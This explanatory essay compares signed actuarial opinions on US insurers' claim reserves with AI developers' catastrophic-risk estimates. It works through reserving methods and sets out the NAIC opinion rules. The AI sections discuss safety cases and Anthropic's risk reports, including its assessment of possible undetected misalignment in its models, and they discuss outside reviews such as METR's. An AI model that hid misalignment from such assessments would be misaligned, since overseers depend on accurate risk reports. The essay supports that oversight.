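# Signed professional opinions on risk estimates: what insurance reserving offers AI safety

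## What is a signed opinion on an estimate, and why consider one for AI risk?

A Statement of Actuarial Opinion is a signed professional judgment about a forecast. In the United States, all but the smallest property and casualty insurers (the companies that cover cars, houses, workplaces and legal liability) must file one every year with their accounts. An actuary, who specializes in the mathematics of insurance, gives an opinion on whether the amount the insurer has set aside for unpaid claims is reasonable. The actuary signs by name before anyone knows what those claims will cost, and the opinion is public.

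Some of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems now also publish forecasts of the chance that those systems will contribute to a catastrophe. Executives approve these forecasts and outside reviewers sometimes comment on them, but AI has no equivalent of the actuary's signed opinion on an insurer's reserves.

### Why insurers have to estimate, and which way managers lean

An insurer collects its premium first and learns the cost afterwards. Suppose an insured driver injures a pedestrian in November. The pedestrian may not sue until the following year, and a court may need several more years to settle the damages. When the insurer closes its books on 31 December, it already owes that money but doesn't know how much. It also owes money for accidents it hasn't heard about yet. The reserve is the amount an insurer records as a liability for unpaid claims from events that have already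 happened. Management decides the amount that goes into the accounts, called the carried reserve, which may differ from the actuary's estimate.

An insurer's surplus is its assets minus its liabilities, and it absorbs the loss if the reserve turns out too small. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Study of Insurance Company Insolvencies from 1969-87* (1990), reserves at the end of 1989 made up two-thirds of the industry's liabilities and were about double its surplus. An insurer with those proportions and a surplus of $100 million would have reserves of about $200 million. Ignoring tax, if claims cost 10% more than expected, the extra $20 million would use up a fifth of the surplus, and if they cost 50% more, they would use up all of it.

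Managers have a reason to prefer a low figure, because every dollar they leave out of the reserve adds a dollar to this year's pre-tax profit, and the correction may not come for years, perhaps under different managers. In the introductory actuarial textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, Friedland points out that an insurer with too small a reserve looks stronger to investors than it is. A struggling insurer can also hide its condition from the regulator until it is too late for the regulator to help. A low estimate can do damage even when managers act in good faith. If they believe past claims cost less than they did, they may cut prices, win customers from competitors, and sell many more policies at a loss.

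There is evidence that some of the error is deliberate. US insurers must report how they later revise their first estimates, so researchers can compare the original and revised figures. Eastman (2017) found signs that insurers whose financial-strength rating fell short of a target had managed their reserves to raise reported income, and no such signs among insurers at or above the target. A single company's revision could be the result of bad luck, but luck is less likely to explain a difference between companies with a motive and companies without one.

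An insurer with a big tax bill, however, has a reason to estimate high, because a larger reserve reduces this year's taxable income. KeAi's *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025), a publisher's account of a study by Jing Rong Goh, Shinichi Kamiya and Pingyi Lou, reports that tax incentives and incentives to improve a regulatory capital ratio both affected insurers' reserve errors. The danger to policyholders comes from low estimates, which can leave the insurer unable to pay.

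### How the signature became compulsory

Policyholders can't easily check any of this. They pay now for a service they may need in ten years, and few of them could get an insurer's detailed finances, let alone interpret them. State regulators were supposed to do the checking for them. *Insurance Regulation* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that an average of at least 12.6 property and casualty insurers a year went into liquidation from 1981 through 1987, up from 6.9 a year over the previous seven years. It also found that regulators generally accepted insurers' own figures without verifying them. The five state departments that GAO visited had fewer than thirty people to analyze 6,450 annual statements, and half of the 48 departments that answered its questionnaire had no actuary working on statements or field examinations.

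The failure of Transit Casualty illustrates the delays. According to the company's receiver, the practices that ruined it began as early as 1980, and a private rating agency had downgraded it by mid-1983. Missouri's regulators started a routine examination in September 1984, finished it in April 1985 and put the company into liquidation that December. Other insurers bore much of the cost because they pay into the state guaranty funds that cover claims against failed companies. In 1987 the funds' national committee expected Transit to cost them about $612 million.

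Friedland traces the requirement for signed opinions to the mid-1970s, when the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, recommended that insurers file an opinion on their reserves. Americans were suing each other more, and a number of insurers had failed, many of them with inadequate reserves. Friedland dates the first state rules to 1980, while the Academy's committee begins its account in 1981, with a New York rule and a set of optional NAIC guidelines. By 1989, 24 states required an opinion from at least some companies. The guidelines called for a "qualified loss reserve specialist" to sign, but a company officer with no actuarial training could declare himself to be one.

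In June 1990 the NAIC closed that gap. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuarial Opinions on Loss Reserves Required in All States Starting in 1990* records that the new rule applied in every state starting with that year's accounts, exempted only the smallest companies, and required the signer to be a qualified actuary. Since 1993 the signer has been called the Appointed Actuary, because the insurer's board must appoint them.

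The best numbers on the reason for the rule come from the Academy's study. Its committee sent questionnaires to state insurance departments about the 153 insurers that had become insolvent from 1969 through 1987. Examiners gave causes for 79 insolvencies, and they named under-reserving in 46 of them, or 58%. Mismanagement came next with 32. (An examiner could name several causes.)

These figures deserve some caution because the examiners assigned causes after the fact, and an insurer that cannot pay its claims will nearly always look under-reserved in hindsight. The Academy is also the actuaries' own organization, and the Casualty Actuarial Society welcomed the 1990 rule as something the profession had sought for at least 15 years. But GAO, which had no such stake, reached similar conclusions. Its *Property and Casualty Insurance*, testimony on two failed insurers, lists understated reserves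 among the most common accounting errors. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (1990) recommended that the NAIC find a way to obtain an independent certification of reserves every year.

The NAIC replied that its new rule already did this, even though an insurer's own employee could still sign. In 1990, then, regulators secured the signature of a qualified person, but only sometimes that of an outsider. This arrangement remains in place. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Loss Reserve Law Manual* (2025) collects the rules of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, most of which substantially follow the NAIC's instructions.

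### Facts, procedures and forecasts

People sign professional statements about quite different kinds of thing, and it matters which.

An accountant who attests to an insurer's annual statement vouches largely for facts, such as which bonds the company owns and what premiums it received. One of the two failed insurers in the GAO testimony did not know how many policies it had issued. That kind of number is already fixed on the day of the audit, so a careful auditor can find it. If the auditor signs a wrong number, someone else can check it and prove the error.

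A signature may instead certify that people followed a procedure. For example, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the AI developer Anthropic has promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass even if its estimate of the risk was badly wrong, provided that staff had completed every step.

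An actuary who signs an opinion is mainly attesting that a forecast is reasonable. Friedland observes that the actual cost of unpaid claims will almost always differ from the estimate, so a miss does not by itself show that the actuary did poor work. A careless estimate can also turn out right by luck. Judging the opinion therefore means asking whether a competent actuary could have defended the estimate with the information available when it was signed. That requires an agreed standard of competent work and someone with the authority to apply it.

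In practice, an opinion also covers procedure. Under the NAIC's 1981 guidelines, the signer stated that the reserves followed accepted reserving standards and met the state's insurance laws. In the same paragraph, the signer made a forecast, stating that the reserves made "a good and sufficient provision" for everything the insurer still had to pay. The signer could check the first two statements against existing rules, but the forecast could be confirmed only after the insurer had made those payments.

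### Estimates of AI risk

AI developers and their critics have borrowed their main tool for this sort of claim, the safety case, from engineering. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts its definition from British defence practice and describes a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. A safety case has an objective (the level of safety the system must reach), arguments that the system reaches it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which all of this holds). Usually the developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides whether to build or release the system.

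*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted it after later disasters. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, shows how the plant meets it. Habli and colleagues favour the approach but concede that it can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge critics' complaint that it lacks robust evidence of effectiveness.

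Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must reach a conclusion about outcomes, so it is not enough to show that the design meets a standard or that staff ran the best available tests. In their illustrative sketch, the developer has to argue that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. An engineer who signed that claim would be signing a forecast, as an actuary does.

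A risk report is an AI developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose, with the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The conclusions are mostly in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful tendencies that their developers did not intend) that it did not know about. It rated the expected harm from the misalignment it did know about as "low".

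Outsiders sometimes see more than what is published. The evaluation group METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic describes such reviews as an experiment, with no well-established organizations or procedures for conducting them.

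As in insurance before 1990, an AI company with money at stake estimates a risk that falls largely on other people, who cannot check the estimate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's share offering on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A financial interest does not determine what a company will do. Eleven days after the offering, for example, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Insurers, too, often reserve prudently. But in both industries, outsiders have no good way to tell a prudent company from a reckless one.

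*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public bears risks from AI developers that it has little ability to scrutinize. Publishing more would only partly help, it argues, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules" on safety testing. A catastrophe from AI could harm people who never dealt with the developer. This is a large difference from insurance, where a company's failure harms its customers, the people they have injured, and the rest of the industry.

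Forecasts in AI safety cases and risk reports could be made subject to a signed opinion like the actuary's, given by a named, qualified person who answers to a profession as well as an employer. Someone with a career to lose might refuse to sign a convenient estimate, and outsiders might notice the missing signature. But actuaries work from long records of past claims, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a signature might only make a guess look more authoritative.

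## How does an actuary estimate what an insurer will owe?

An insurer tends to pay the claims from one year's accidents at about the same pace as it paid the previous year's. If it has usually paid about 60% of the final bill after twelve months, an actuary can estimate the rest of the bill for the latest accidents from what it has paid on them so far. The chain-ladder method does this systematically. OpenActTexts' *Loss Reserving*, a chapter of an open online textbook, calls it the most widely used way to estimate reserves and says it was firmly established in practice by the early 1970s.

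### The chain-ladder method

An imaginary car insurer opened three years ago. The table shows its running total of payments on each year's accidents, in millions of dollars, with projections in italics. To keep the example small, we assume the insurer finishes paying for each year's accidents by the third column.

| Year of accident | Paid after 1 year | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 3 years | Still to pay |
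|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 60 | 66 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 44 | 66 | *72.6* | *6.6* |
| Year 3 | 50 | *75* | *82.5* | *32.5* |

Between the first and second columns, the total for year 1 grew from 40 to 60 and the total for year 2 grew from 44 to 66. The actuary adds the two years together in each column and divides the second sum by the first, which gives a growth factor of 126/84 = 1.5. Only year 1 has reached the third column, so the next factor, 66/60 = 1.1, comes from that year alone.

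The actuary then applies these factors to the unfinished years. Year 2 should end at 66 × 1.1 = 72.6, which leaves 6.6 to pay. Year 3 needs both factors and should end at 50 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 82.5, which leaves 32.5. The insurer owes an estimated $39.1 million in total. This includes accidents nobody has reported yet, because late reports also raised the totals of the earlier years.

Real tables are bigger and call for more judgment. In a ten-year example for US car insurance, Friedland computes several averages of each factor, some over five years, some over three, and one that drops the highest and lowest values. A short average reflects a recent change sooner, but one unusual year can distort it. The actuary must also choose a "tail factor" for payments made after the last column. Some American workers' compensation and medical malpractice claims take more than fifteen years to settle. An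 error in the tail factor affects the estimate for every accident year in the table.

The kind of insurance determines how much of the estimate is a forecast. Friedland's industry figures show that by the end of 2007, US insurers had paid 91% of the estimated cost of that year's physical damage to insured cars. They had paid 1% of the estimated cost for medical malpractice policies that cover incidents in the policy year, no matter how late the patient sues.

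### When the past misleads

An actuary who uses chain ladder assumes that the insurer has handled claims consistently and has kept selling a similar mix of policies. Suppose the imaginary insurer's staff worked faster in year 3, and at the old pace would have paid 46 instead of 50. The true total for the year is then 46 × 1.65 = 75.9, so the insurer has 25.9 left to pay, and the estimate of 32.5 is too high. A slowdown is more dangerous because late payments make the insurer look healthier than it is. If a court backlog cut first-year payments from 55 to 50, the true total is 55 × 1.65 = 90.75, and the estimate is 8.25 too low.

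In *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972), Bornhuetter and Ferguson list court backlogs, inflation and changes in claims handling among the many things that disturb these patterns. (IBNR stands for "incurred but not reported".) Their company set up a special reserve in March 1970 because of a mail strike.

The table alone may not show what has changed. Friedland describes a car insurer whose average open injury claim, measured at the end of the accident year, rose from about $9,200 for 2002 to about $20,000 for 2008, far faster than inflation. Claims staff might have started estimating individual cases more cautiously, or they might have settled small claims sooner, leaving a more expensive group open. These explanations require different corrections, so the actuary has to ask the claims department and then check its answer against the data.

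US actuaries have a binding standard for this work, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007). Under it, they should consider whether conditions have changed in ways that past data don't adequately reflect, and they may rely on management's account of those changes unless it appears unreasonable. Friedland is stricter, and warns actuaries to confirm any report of change, or of no change, before accepting it. The stricter rule seems better because managers have reasons to prefer a low estimate.

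Inflation can make the estimate wrong even when the claims department changes nothing. The factors already reflect past inflation, so the estimate is too low if prices start to rise faster. If every remaining payment is 10% higher than the factors imply, the imaginary insurer owes $43 million.

Unexpected costs from an old year can also raise the estimates for later years. If year 1 had ended at $72 million instead of $66 million, the last factor would have been 1.2. That extra $6 million would have raised the reserve for the two later years by $14.1 million, from $39.1 million to $53.2 million. Bornhuetter and Ferguson call this snowballing. The actuary must decide whether the extra cost was a fluke or the start of a trend, and in this example has only one data point.

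A new type of claim may have no relevant history. The American Academy of Actuaries' 2008 practice guide, *Statements of Actuarial Opinion on Property and Casualty Loss Reserves*, reports that regulators expected actuaries to comment on new or unusual exposures that an insurer's history might not reflect. With the housing market in trouble that year, regulators also wanted actuaries who cited economic conditions as a risk to try to quantify the effect.

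### Adding a prior expectation

Chain ladder is least reliable when an accident year is young and the insurer has paid very little. *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) includes an extreme example from mortgage guarantee insurance. The newest year had payments of 13,121, which the factors multiplied more than 120-fold, to about 1.66 million. One more early claim of 1,000 would have added over 120,000 to the projected total.

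Bornhuetter and Ferguson's remedy starts with what the actuary expected the year to cost before seeing any of its claims. That expectation usually comes from the premium. If the insurer collected $100 million and expects to spend 75 cents of each dollar on claims, the prior expectation is $75 million. The actuary then uses the development factors only to calculate how much of a year's cost normally emerges later. For year 3 of the example, the combined factor is 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, so the share still to come is 1 − 1/1.65, or 39.4%. The estimate of unpaid claims is 39.4% of $75 million, or $29.5 million, compared with $32.5 million under chain ladder.

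Adding the 50 already paid gives a total of 79.5 for the year, which is a weighted average of the chain-ladder total (82.5, weighted 60.6%) and the prior expectation (75, weighted 39.4%). As the year matures, the share still to be paid shrinks, so the claims data get more weight.

Chain ladder and Bornhuetter-Ferguson respond differently to a freak accident. If a single $5 million claim raises first-year payments from $50 million to $55 million, chain ladder adds a further $3.25 million for unpaid claims, because it projects them in proportion to payments so far. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate of unpaid claims doesn't change. That is an advantage if the accident was bad luck, but not if it was an early sign of a bad year. Bornhuetter and Ferguson thought it more prudent to rely on expected losses when in doubt, especially for thin data, volatile lines and new kinds of business.

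The weak point is the prior. An insurer that has underpriced its policies probably expects low claims, and that optimism can carry over into the reserve. With a prior of 65 instead of 75, the estimated unpaid amount for year 3 drops to 25.6. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised choosing a high figure where the prior was uncertain, though "not so conservative as to run afoul of the Internal Revenue Service". Standard No. 43 instead requires actuaries to use assumptions with no known significant bias, high or low, relative to the quantity they say they are estimating.

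### The central estimate and the range of reasonable estimates

Actuaries must therefore state which quantity they are estimating, such as an average, a median, or a deliberately high figure. Under the standard, "best estimate" is not a sufficient description because it doesn't identify the quantity. One permitted choice is the actuarial central estimate, which the Actuarial Standards Board defines as "an expected value over the range of reasonably possible outcomes".

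An expected value is a probability-weighted average of outcomes, but the words "reasonably possible" exclude some outcomes. Actuaries may omit extreme events if they cannot reliably estimate how much those events would add to the average. An appendix to the standard gives "the next asbestos" as an example, meaning a future wave of mass lawsuits over a harm nobody has identified yet. It also cites the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Many estimates of the resulting liability proved much too pessimistic, and most insurers had kept them out of their accounts.

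When the Board consulted on an early draft, some actuaries objected that leaving out remote outcomes could bias the estimate low. They were right about the arithmetic. If the imaginary insurer faced a 1% chance of an extra $500 million in claims, the full average would be $5 million higher than the central estimate. But an actuary who can't tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance doesn't know whether to add $5 million or $500,000. The Board kept the exclusion but softened the wording. The rule is sensible for ordinary uncertainty but awkward to borrow for AI, where people want the remote catastrophe estimated.

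Competent actuaries will disagree even within the range of reasonably possible outcomes. Under Standard No. 43, they should consider several methods, and explain their choice if they use only one for any material part of the estimate. Friedland's nationwide car insurance data are about as plentiful and stable as such data get. Yet for the newest year, the projection from payments alone was 3% higher than the projection from reported claims, which also include the insurers' estimates for open cases. The unpaid amounts differed by about 5%. Friedland adds that actuaries with the same data often select different factors, sometimes materially different ones.

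Actuaries therefore use a range of reasonable estimates. Standard No. 43 describes a range in which each figure is a reasonable estimate on its own, though it doesn't formally define the phrase. Under the companion standard on opinions, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024), the carried reserve passes if it falls within this range, meaning among the figures that an actuary could arrive at under the standards and that the signing actuary finds reasonable.

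For the imaginary insurer, chain ladder gives a total of 39.1. Using Bornhuetter-Ferguson for year 3, with the prior of 75, lowers the total to 36.1. An actuary who distrusts the last factor because it comes from a single year might look at similar insurers and choose 1.13 instead of 1.1, which raises the chain-ladder total to 43.3. After trying these and a few other variations, the actuary sets the range at 35 to 45. The actuary chooses these endpoints by judgment rather than by formula, and a colleague might defend 34 to 44.

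Management could then carry any reserve from $35 million to $45 million, and it would be reasonable. Carrying $35 million instead of $45 million would make this year's pre-tax profit $10 million higher.

### Process, parameter and model uncertainty

The range of $35 million to $45 million contains defensible estimates of the average amount the insurer will pay. Actual payments can be far from the average, so they may fall outside the range. Someone who suspects that a die is slightly loaded might reasonably put its average roll anywhere between 3.3 and 3.7, but the next roll could still be a 1 or a 6.

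Standard No. 43 distinguishes three sources of error. Process risk is the chance variation that would remain even if the actuary knew every parameter. With a true factor of 1.1, one year's payments might still grow by 8% and another's by 13%. Parameter risk is the risk that the factors are wrong, for instance because 1.1 came from one unusual year. Model risk is the risk that the approach is wrong for the circumstances, as when the actuary multiplies past payments after the claims department has changed how it handles claims.

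Mack found a way to measure process and parameter error together for chain ladder, without assuming any particular probability distribution for the claims. The result is a standard error, which indicates the typical size of a miss. For a single accident year *i*, its square is

s.e.(Rᵢ)² = Cᵢ² × Σₖ (σₖ² / fₖ²) × (1/Cᵢₖ + 1/Sₖ)

Here Rᵢ is the unpaid amount for that year, Cᵢ is its projected total, and the sum runs over the steps *k* the year has yet to go through. The growth factor for a step is fₖ, and σₖ² measures how widely individual years have scattered around it. In the last bracket, 1/Cᵢₖ represents process error, where Cᵢₖ is the year's paid or projected amount at the start of the step. The term 1/Sₖ represents parameter error, where Sₖ is the combined amount at the start of the same step for the older years that supplied the factor. More history makes Sₖ larger, which reduces parameter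 error but not process error.

For the imaginary insurer, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which absurdly implies that three years of history are enough to predict future payments perfectly. The formula can only measure variation that has already happened, and this history shows none. Payments in years 1 and 2 both grew by a factor of exactly 1.5, so the first step has no scatter. The last step has only one observation, so its scatter can't be measured. Mack extrapolates it from earlier steps, but the only earlier value here is zero.

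In one of Mack's own examples, a regular ten-year table, the standard error was 13% of the total reserve. The same percentage would give the imaginary insurer a standard error of about $5.1 million. If actual payments followed a bell-shaped distribution centred on $39.1 million, a 95% interval would run from roughly $29 million to $49 million, and there would be about a one-in-three chance of payments falling outside the range of $35 million to $45 million. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, a companion paper by Mack, explains how to build confidence intervals from the standard error.

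That interval still leaves out model error. Mack warned that the standard error does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will not follow the past. For the mortgage guarantee data, chain ladder gave a reserve of 14.5 million with a standard error of 26%. A regression method applied to the same table gave 22 million, nearly two standard errors higher.

Later tests suggest that the warning deserved attention. In *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*, Meyers (2013) used a public database to compare predictions with what insurers later paid. The database holds hundreds of claims tables with known outcomes, according to Meyers's monograph of the same name (2021). Mack's model understated how much outcomes varied when the data combined payments with estimates for open cases, and its predictions tended to be too high when the data included only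 payments. Meyers acknowledged that someone should repeat the study on other time periods, since a single period may have had an unusual trend.

Standard No. 43 neither requires nor forbids actuaries to measure uncertainty, so an actuary may arrive at a range of 35 to 45 without computing a standard error.

### What the estimate depends on

Reserving works best with many similar claims, a stable past and frequent feedback, and evidence about AI catastrophes may offer none of these. Having many claims helps because chance variations partly cancel out. If claims are independent, an insurer with 100 times as many claims has a tenth of the chance variation relative to its total. But inflation or a court ruling can affect all the claims at once, and having more claims doesn't reduce that risk.

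The claims in a table also have to be alike, which limits how many it can include. Bornhuetter and Ferguson describe an insurer that combines personal and commercial car policies in one table. The combined factors work as long as the proportions of the two businesses stay the same, but become unreliable if commercial policies develop more slowly and grow by 25% a year while personal policies grow by 5%. Splitting the table fixes this as long as each part has enough claims to show a pattern.

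Stability matters because the actuary assumes past growth rates will continue. Mack's formula also requires accident years to be independent, and he notes that a major change in claims handling can violate this condition by affecting several years at once. On the data that included open-case estimates, Meyers got noticeably better predictions from a model that allowed for correlation between accident years.

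Actuaries discover such problems by comparing their forecasts with what the insurer later pays. The actuary expects the imaginary insurer to pay $25 million on year 3 accidents and $6.6 million on year 2 accidents over the next twelve months. Those payments make up $31.6 million of the $39.1 million forecast, so the actuary can test about four-fifths of it within a year. If payments come to $40 million, something is wrong, and the accident year in which the excess appears is a clue to the cause. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended making this comparison continuously and suggested ways to divide the expected payments into quarters. The measure of uncertainty needs a separate check. Shapland (2019), in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models*, argues that once the theory has passed scrutiny, comparing past predictions with actual outcomes is the only way to learn much about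 a model's quality.

In medical malpractice the same check takes far longer. An insurer that has paid 1% of a year's expected cost has learned very little about the other 99%, and it may sell several more years of policies at the wrong price before it finds out.

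## What exactly does the actuary sign, and what does it say about uncertainty?

US insurers close their books on 31 December. The annual accounts and the actuarial opinion are both due by 1 March, according to the filing checklist of the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance. By then the imaginary car insurer has made at most two months of the payments its actuary is estimating.

State laws, such as the Washington State Legislature's *Statement of actuarial opinion*, leave the contents of the opinion to the NAIC's instructions, which the NAIC revises from time to time. NAIC's minutes, *Accounting Practices and Procedures (E) Task Force* (2026), record that a working group adopted the latest changes on 5 March for use with the 2026 accounts. Most of the changes clarify points that actuaries had interpreted differently, according to NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025).

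*Actuarial Opinion*, the full text of the NAIC's instructions, sets out the basic structure. The actuary writes and signs four labelled sections (identification, scope, opinion and relevant comments) and fills in two forms, Exhibit A and Exhibit B.

### Identification and scope

In the identification section, actuaries give their qualifications, the date the board appointed them, and their relationship to the insurer, which shows whether they are employees or outside consultants. The actuary's printed name, employer, address, telephone number and email appear below the signature. Nine of the 52 jurisdictions in the American Academy of Actuaries' law manual still require a handwritten signature on paper from their own insurers' actuaries.

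The actuary states in the scope section which reserves the opinion covers. Exhibit A lists the amounts as of 31 December. The actuary also gives the last date on which they considered new information. If that date is 10 February and a court changes the rules on injury damages on 20 February, the opinion does not reflect the ruling.

Actuaries don't audit the insurer's claims data. They name the person at the company who prepared it, and state that they evaluated it for reasonableness and consistency and that it reconciles with Schedule P, the tables of claims history in the insurer's accounts. NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026), a draft that state regulators published in July, warns that outside auditors generally test the latest year's claim payments, while actuaries often project from running totals that go back many years.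 In the imaginary insurer's table, year 1's second total, 60, is used to calculate both growth factors. If someone recorded it wrongly last year, an auditor who tests this year's payments could easily miss the mistake.

### A reasonable provision

In the opinion section, the actuary makes three standard statements about the carried reserves: they meet the state's insurance laws, follow accepted actuarial standards, and make "a reasonable provision" for everything the insurer still owes on its claims, including the cost of handling them, such as lawyers' fees.

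The word "reasonable" is safer for the signer than the "good and sufficient provision" of the 1981 guidelines, because later payments could prove that a provision was insufficient but could not, on their own, prove that it was unreasonable.

Standard No. 36, the Actuarial Standards Board's standard on these opinions, does not require the actuary to examine whether the insurer has enough assets to back its reserves, so the opinion covers less than a policyholder might suppose. An insurer with reasonable reserves could still fail because its investments collapsed or because it charged too little for next year's policies.

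Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, and the actuary gives an opinion on the reserves both before and after deducting what reinsurers should pay. The second figure is too low if a reinsurer can't or won't pay. Actuaries must therefore comment on whether the insurer can collect, though they give no opinion on any reinsurer's finances. Before commenting, they should ask management about any problems collecting, look up the reinsurers' credit ratings and check for reinsurers' payments that are more than ninety days overdue.

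The signing actuary may also have to rely on another actuary's analysis, for example for the insurer's share of an industry pool. If that analysis supports a material part of the reserves and the signer did not direct it, the signer must name the other actuary in the opinion. Under the 2026 changes, the signer must also record in the supporting report how much of the reserve depends on the analysis and whether they reviewed it.

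### Five possible opinions

The actuary reaches one of five conclusions about the carried reserve and enters the letter for it in Exhibit B. The table applies each conclusion to the imaginary insurer, whose range is $35 million to $45 million.

| Situation | Opinion | Letter | What the actuary must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer carries $37 million | Reasonable | R | No further figure |
| Insurer carries $34 million | Deficient or inadequate | I | The lowest reasonable amount, $35 million |
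| Insurer carries $46 million | Redundant or excessive | E | The highest reasonable amount, $45 million |
| Actuary can't judge part of the reserve | Qualified | Q | The items, the reasons, and the amounts if the insurer discloses them |
| Actuary can't reach a conclusion | No opinion | N | The reasons |

A "qualified" opinion is one limited by an exception. Suppose the insurer had also taken over some old asbestos policies, and held $3 million in reserves for them and $37 million for its car claims. If the actuary can't make a reasonable estimate for the asbestos claims, they exclude that item from the opinion, explain why, and state whether the other $37 million is reasonable. They don't have to qualify the opinion over an item they reasonably believe is unlikely to be material. If a computer failure had destroyed half the insurer's payment records, the actuary might have too little data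 to support any conclusion, and would then issue a statement of no opinion.

The boundary between "reasonable" and "deficient" is sharper than the evidence behind it. The insurer passes with $35 million and fails with $34.9 million, yet a colleague with a range of 34 to 44 would have passed both. Management therefore has a reason to argue with the actuary about the last million, or to look for a more agreeable one. (An insurer that replaces its actuary must tell the regulator about recent disagreements.)

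An outsider who reads a "reasonable" opinion learns very little about where in the range the reserve lies. An insurer carrying $35 million and one carrying $45 million would get the same letter R. The public learns more about the range when an insurer's reserve falls outside it, because the actuary then has to disclose one end of it.

### The materiality standard and the risk of a larger shortfall

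The actuary discusses uncertainty in the relevant comments section, starting with the major risk factors for this particular insurer. The actuary then sets a materiality standard, the dollar amount of shortfall that would matter for the insurer, and explains the basis for it. The Actuarial Standards Board suggests bases such as a percentage of surplus, a percentage of reserves, or the loss that would trigger action by the regulator. If the imaginary insurer has a surplus of $20 million, the actuary might choose 20% of it, or $4 million.

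The actuary must also state, yes or no, whether there are significant risks that could produce a shortfall larger than the materiality standard. Actuaries call this the risk of material adverse deviation. Under Standard No. 36, the answer should be yes if the carried reserve plus the materiality standard falls within the range of reasonable estimates.

If the insurer carries $37 million, the sum is $41 million, which is inside the range of $35 million to $45 million. The actuary should therefore answer yes, even though the same document calls the reserve reasonable. The two statements are consistent because another competent actuary could have estimated $41 million from the same data. If that estimate was the better one, the insurer could face a $4 million shortfall without any bad luck.

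With a carried reserve of $42 million, the sum would be $46 million, just outside the range. The actuary would no longer have to answer yes under the test, but may still do so after considering everything else they know about the company.

An answer of no does not mean that a material shortfall is very unlikely, because actual payments vary more widely than reasonable estimates do. Suppose payments follow the bell-shaped distribution from the previous section, centred on $39.1 million with a standard error of about $5.1 million. An insurer carrying reserves of $42 million would then have about a 9% chance of a shortfall above $4 million, and one carrying $37 million would have about a 35% chance. Both figures leave out model risk. Standard No. 36 does not set a probability at which a risk becomes significant, so two actuaries who agreed on the 9% could still give different answers.

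The choice of materiality standard can also change the answer, even if the insurer and its claims stay the same. Suppose the regulator would step in if the insurer's surplus fell from $20 million to $8 million, and the actuary used that $12 million loss as the standard. Adding it to the carried reserve of $37 million gives $49 million, well outside the range, so the actuary could answer no. Publishing the amount and its basis lets a reader who thinks $12 million is too high discount the answer, which is a good reason to require it.

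NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026), a draft checklist for the state regulators' analysts who review these filings, includes a separate screening test called the Bright Line Indicator. If an insurer triggers it and the actuary has answered no, the analyst should ask the actuary to explain.

A reader can sometimes infer how high the actuary's range could go, even though the actuary doesn't publish it. If an insurer carries $37 million in reserves, the materiality standard is $4 million, and the actuary has followed the test and answered no, the top of the range must be below $41 million. A yes reveals less because the actuary may have given it for other reasons.

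### Why regulators wanted a yes or no

The requirement came out of a 2002 argument about how much an actuary should disclose. Sclafane's *Actuaries Complain NAIC Moves Too Fast* reported that regulators were unhappy with what they learned from the opinion. John Purple, the chief actuary of Connecticut's insurance department, led the group rewriting the instructions. He said that if a company set its reserves at the low end of a range, "we want to know that", but the opinion didn't show it.

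The group's early drafts put the actuary's best estimate and range in the opinion itself. Actuaries and insurers objected because the opinion is public. Andrea Sweeny, who chaired the responsible committee of the American Academy of Actuaries, wrote that she knew of no other balance-sheet item with two competing sets of public numbers. She warned of consequences for tax and securities disclosure, and said that competitors might obtain the estimates. Stephen Broadie of the National Association of Independent Insurers thought that compulsory disclosure would give the estimates an "artificial precision". Purple accepted that publishing a second number would put actuaries in conflict with their clients, and the group moved the estimates to a confidential report.

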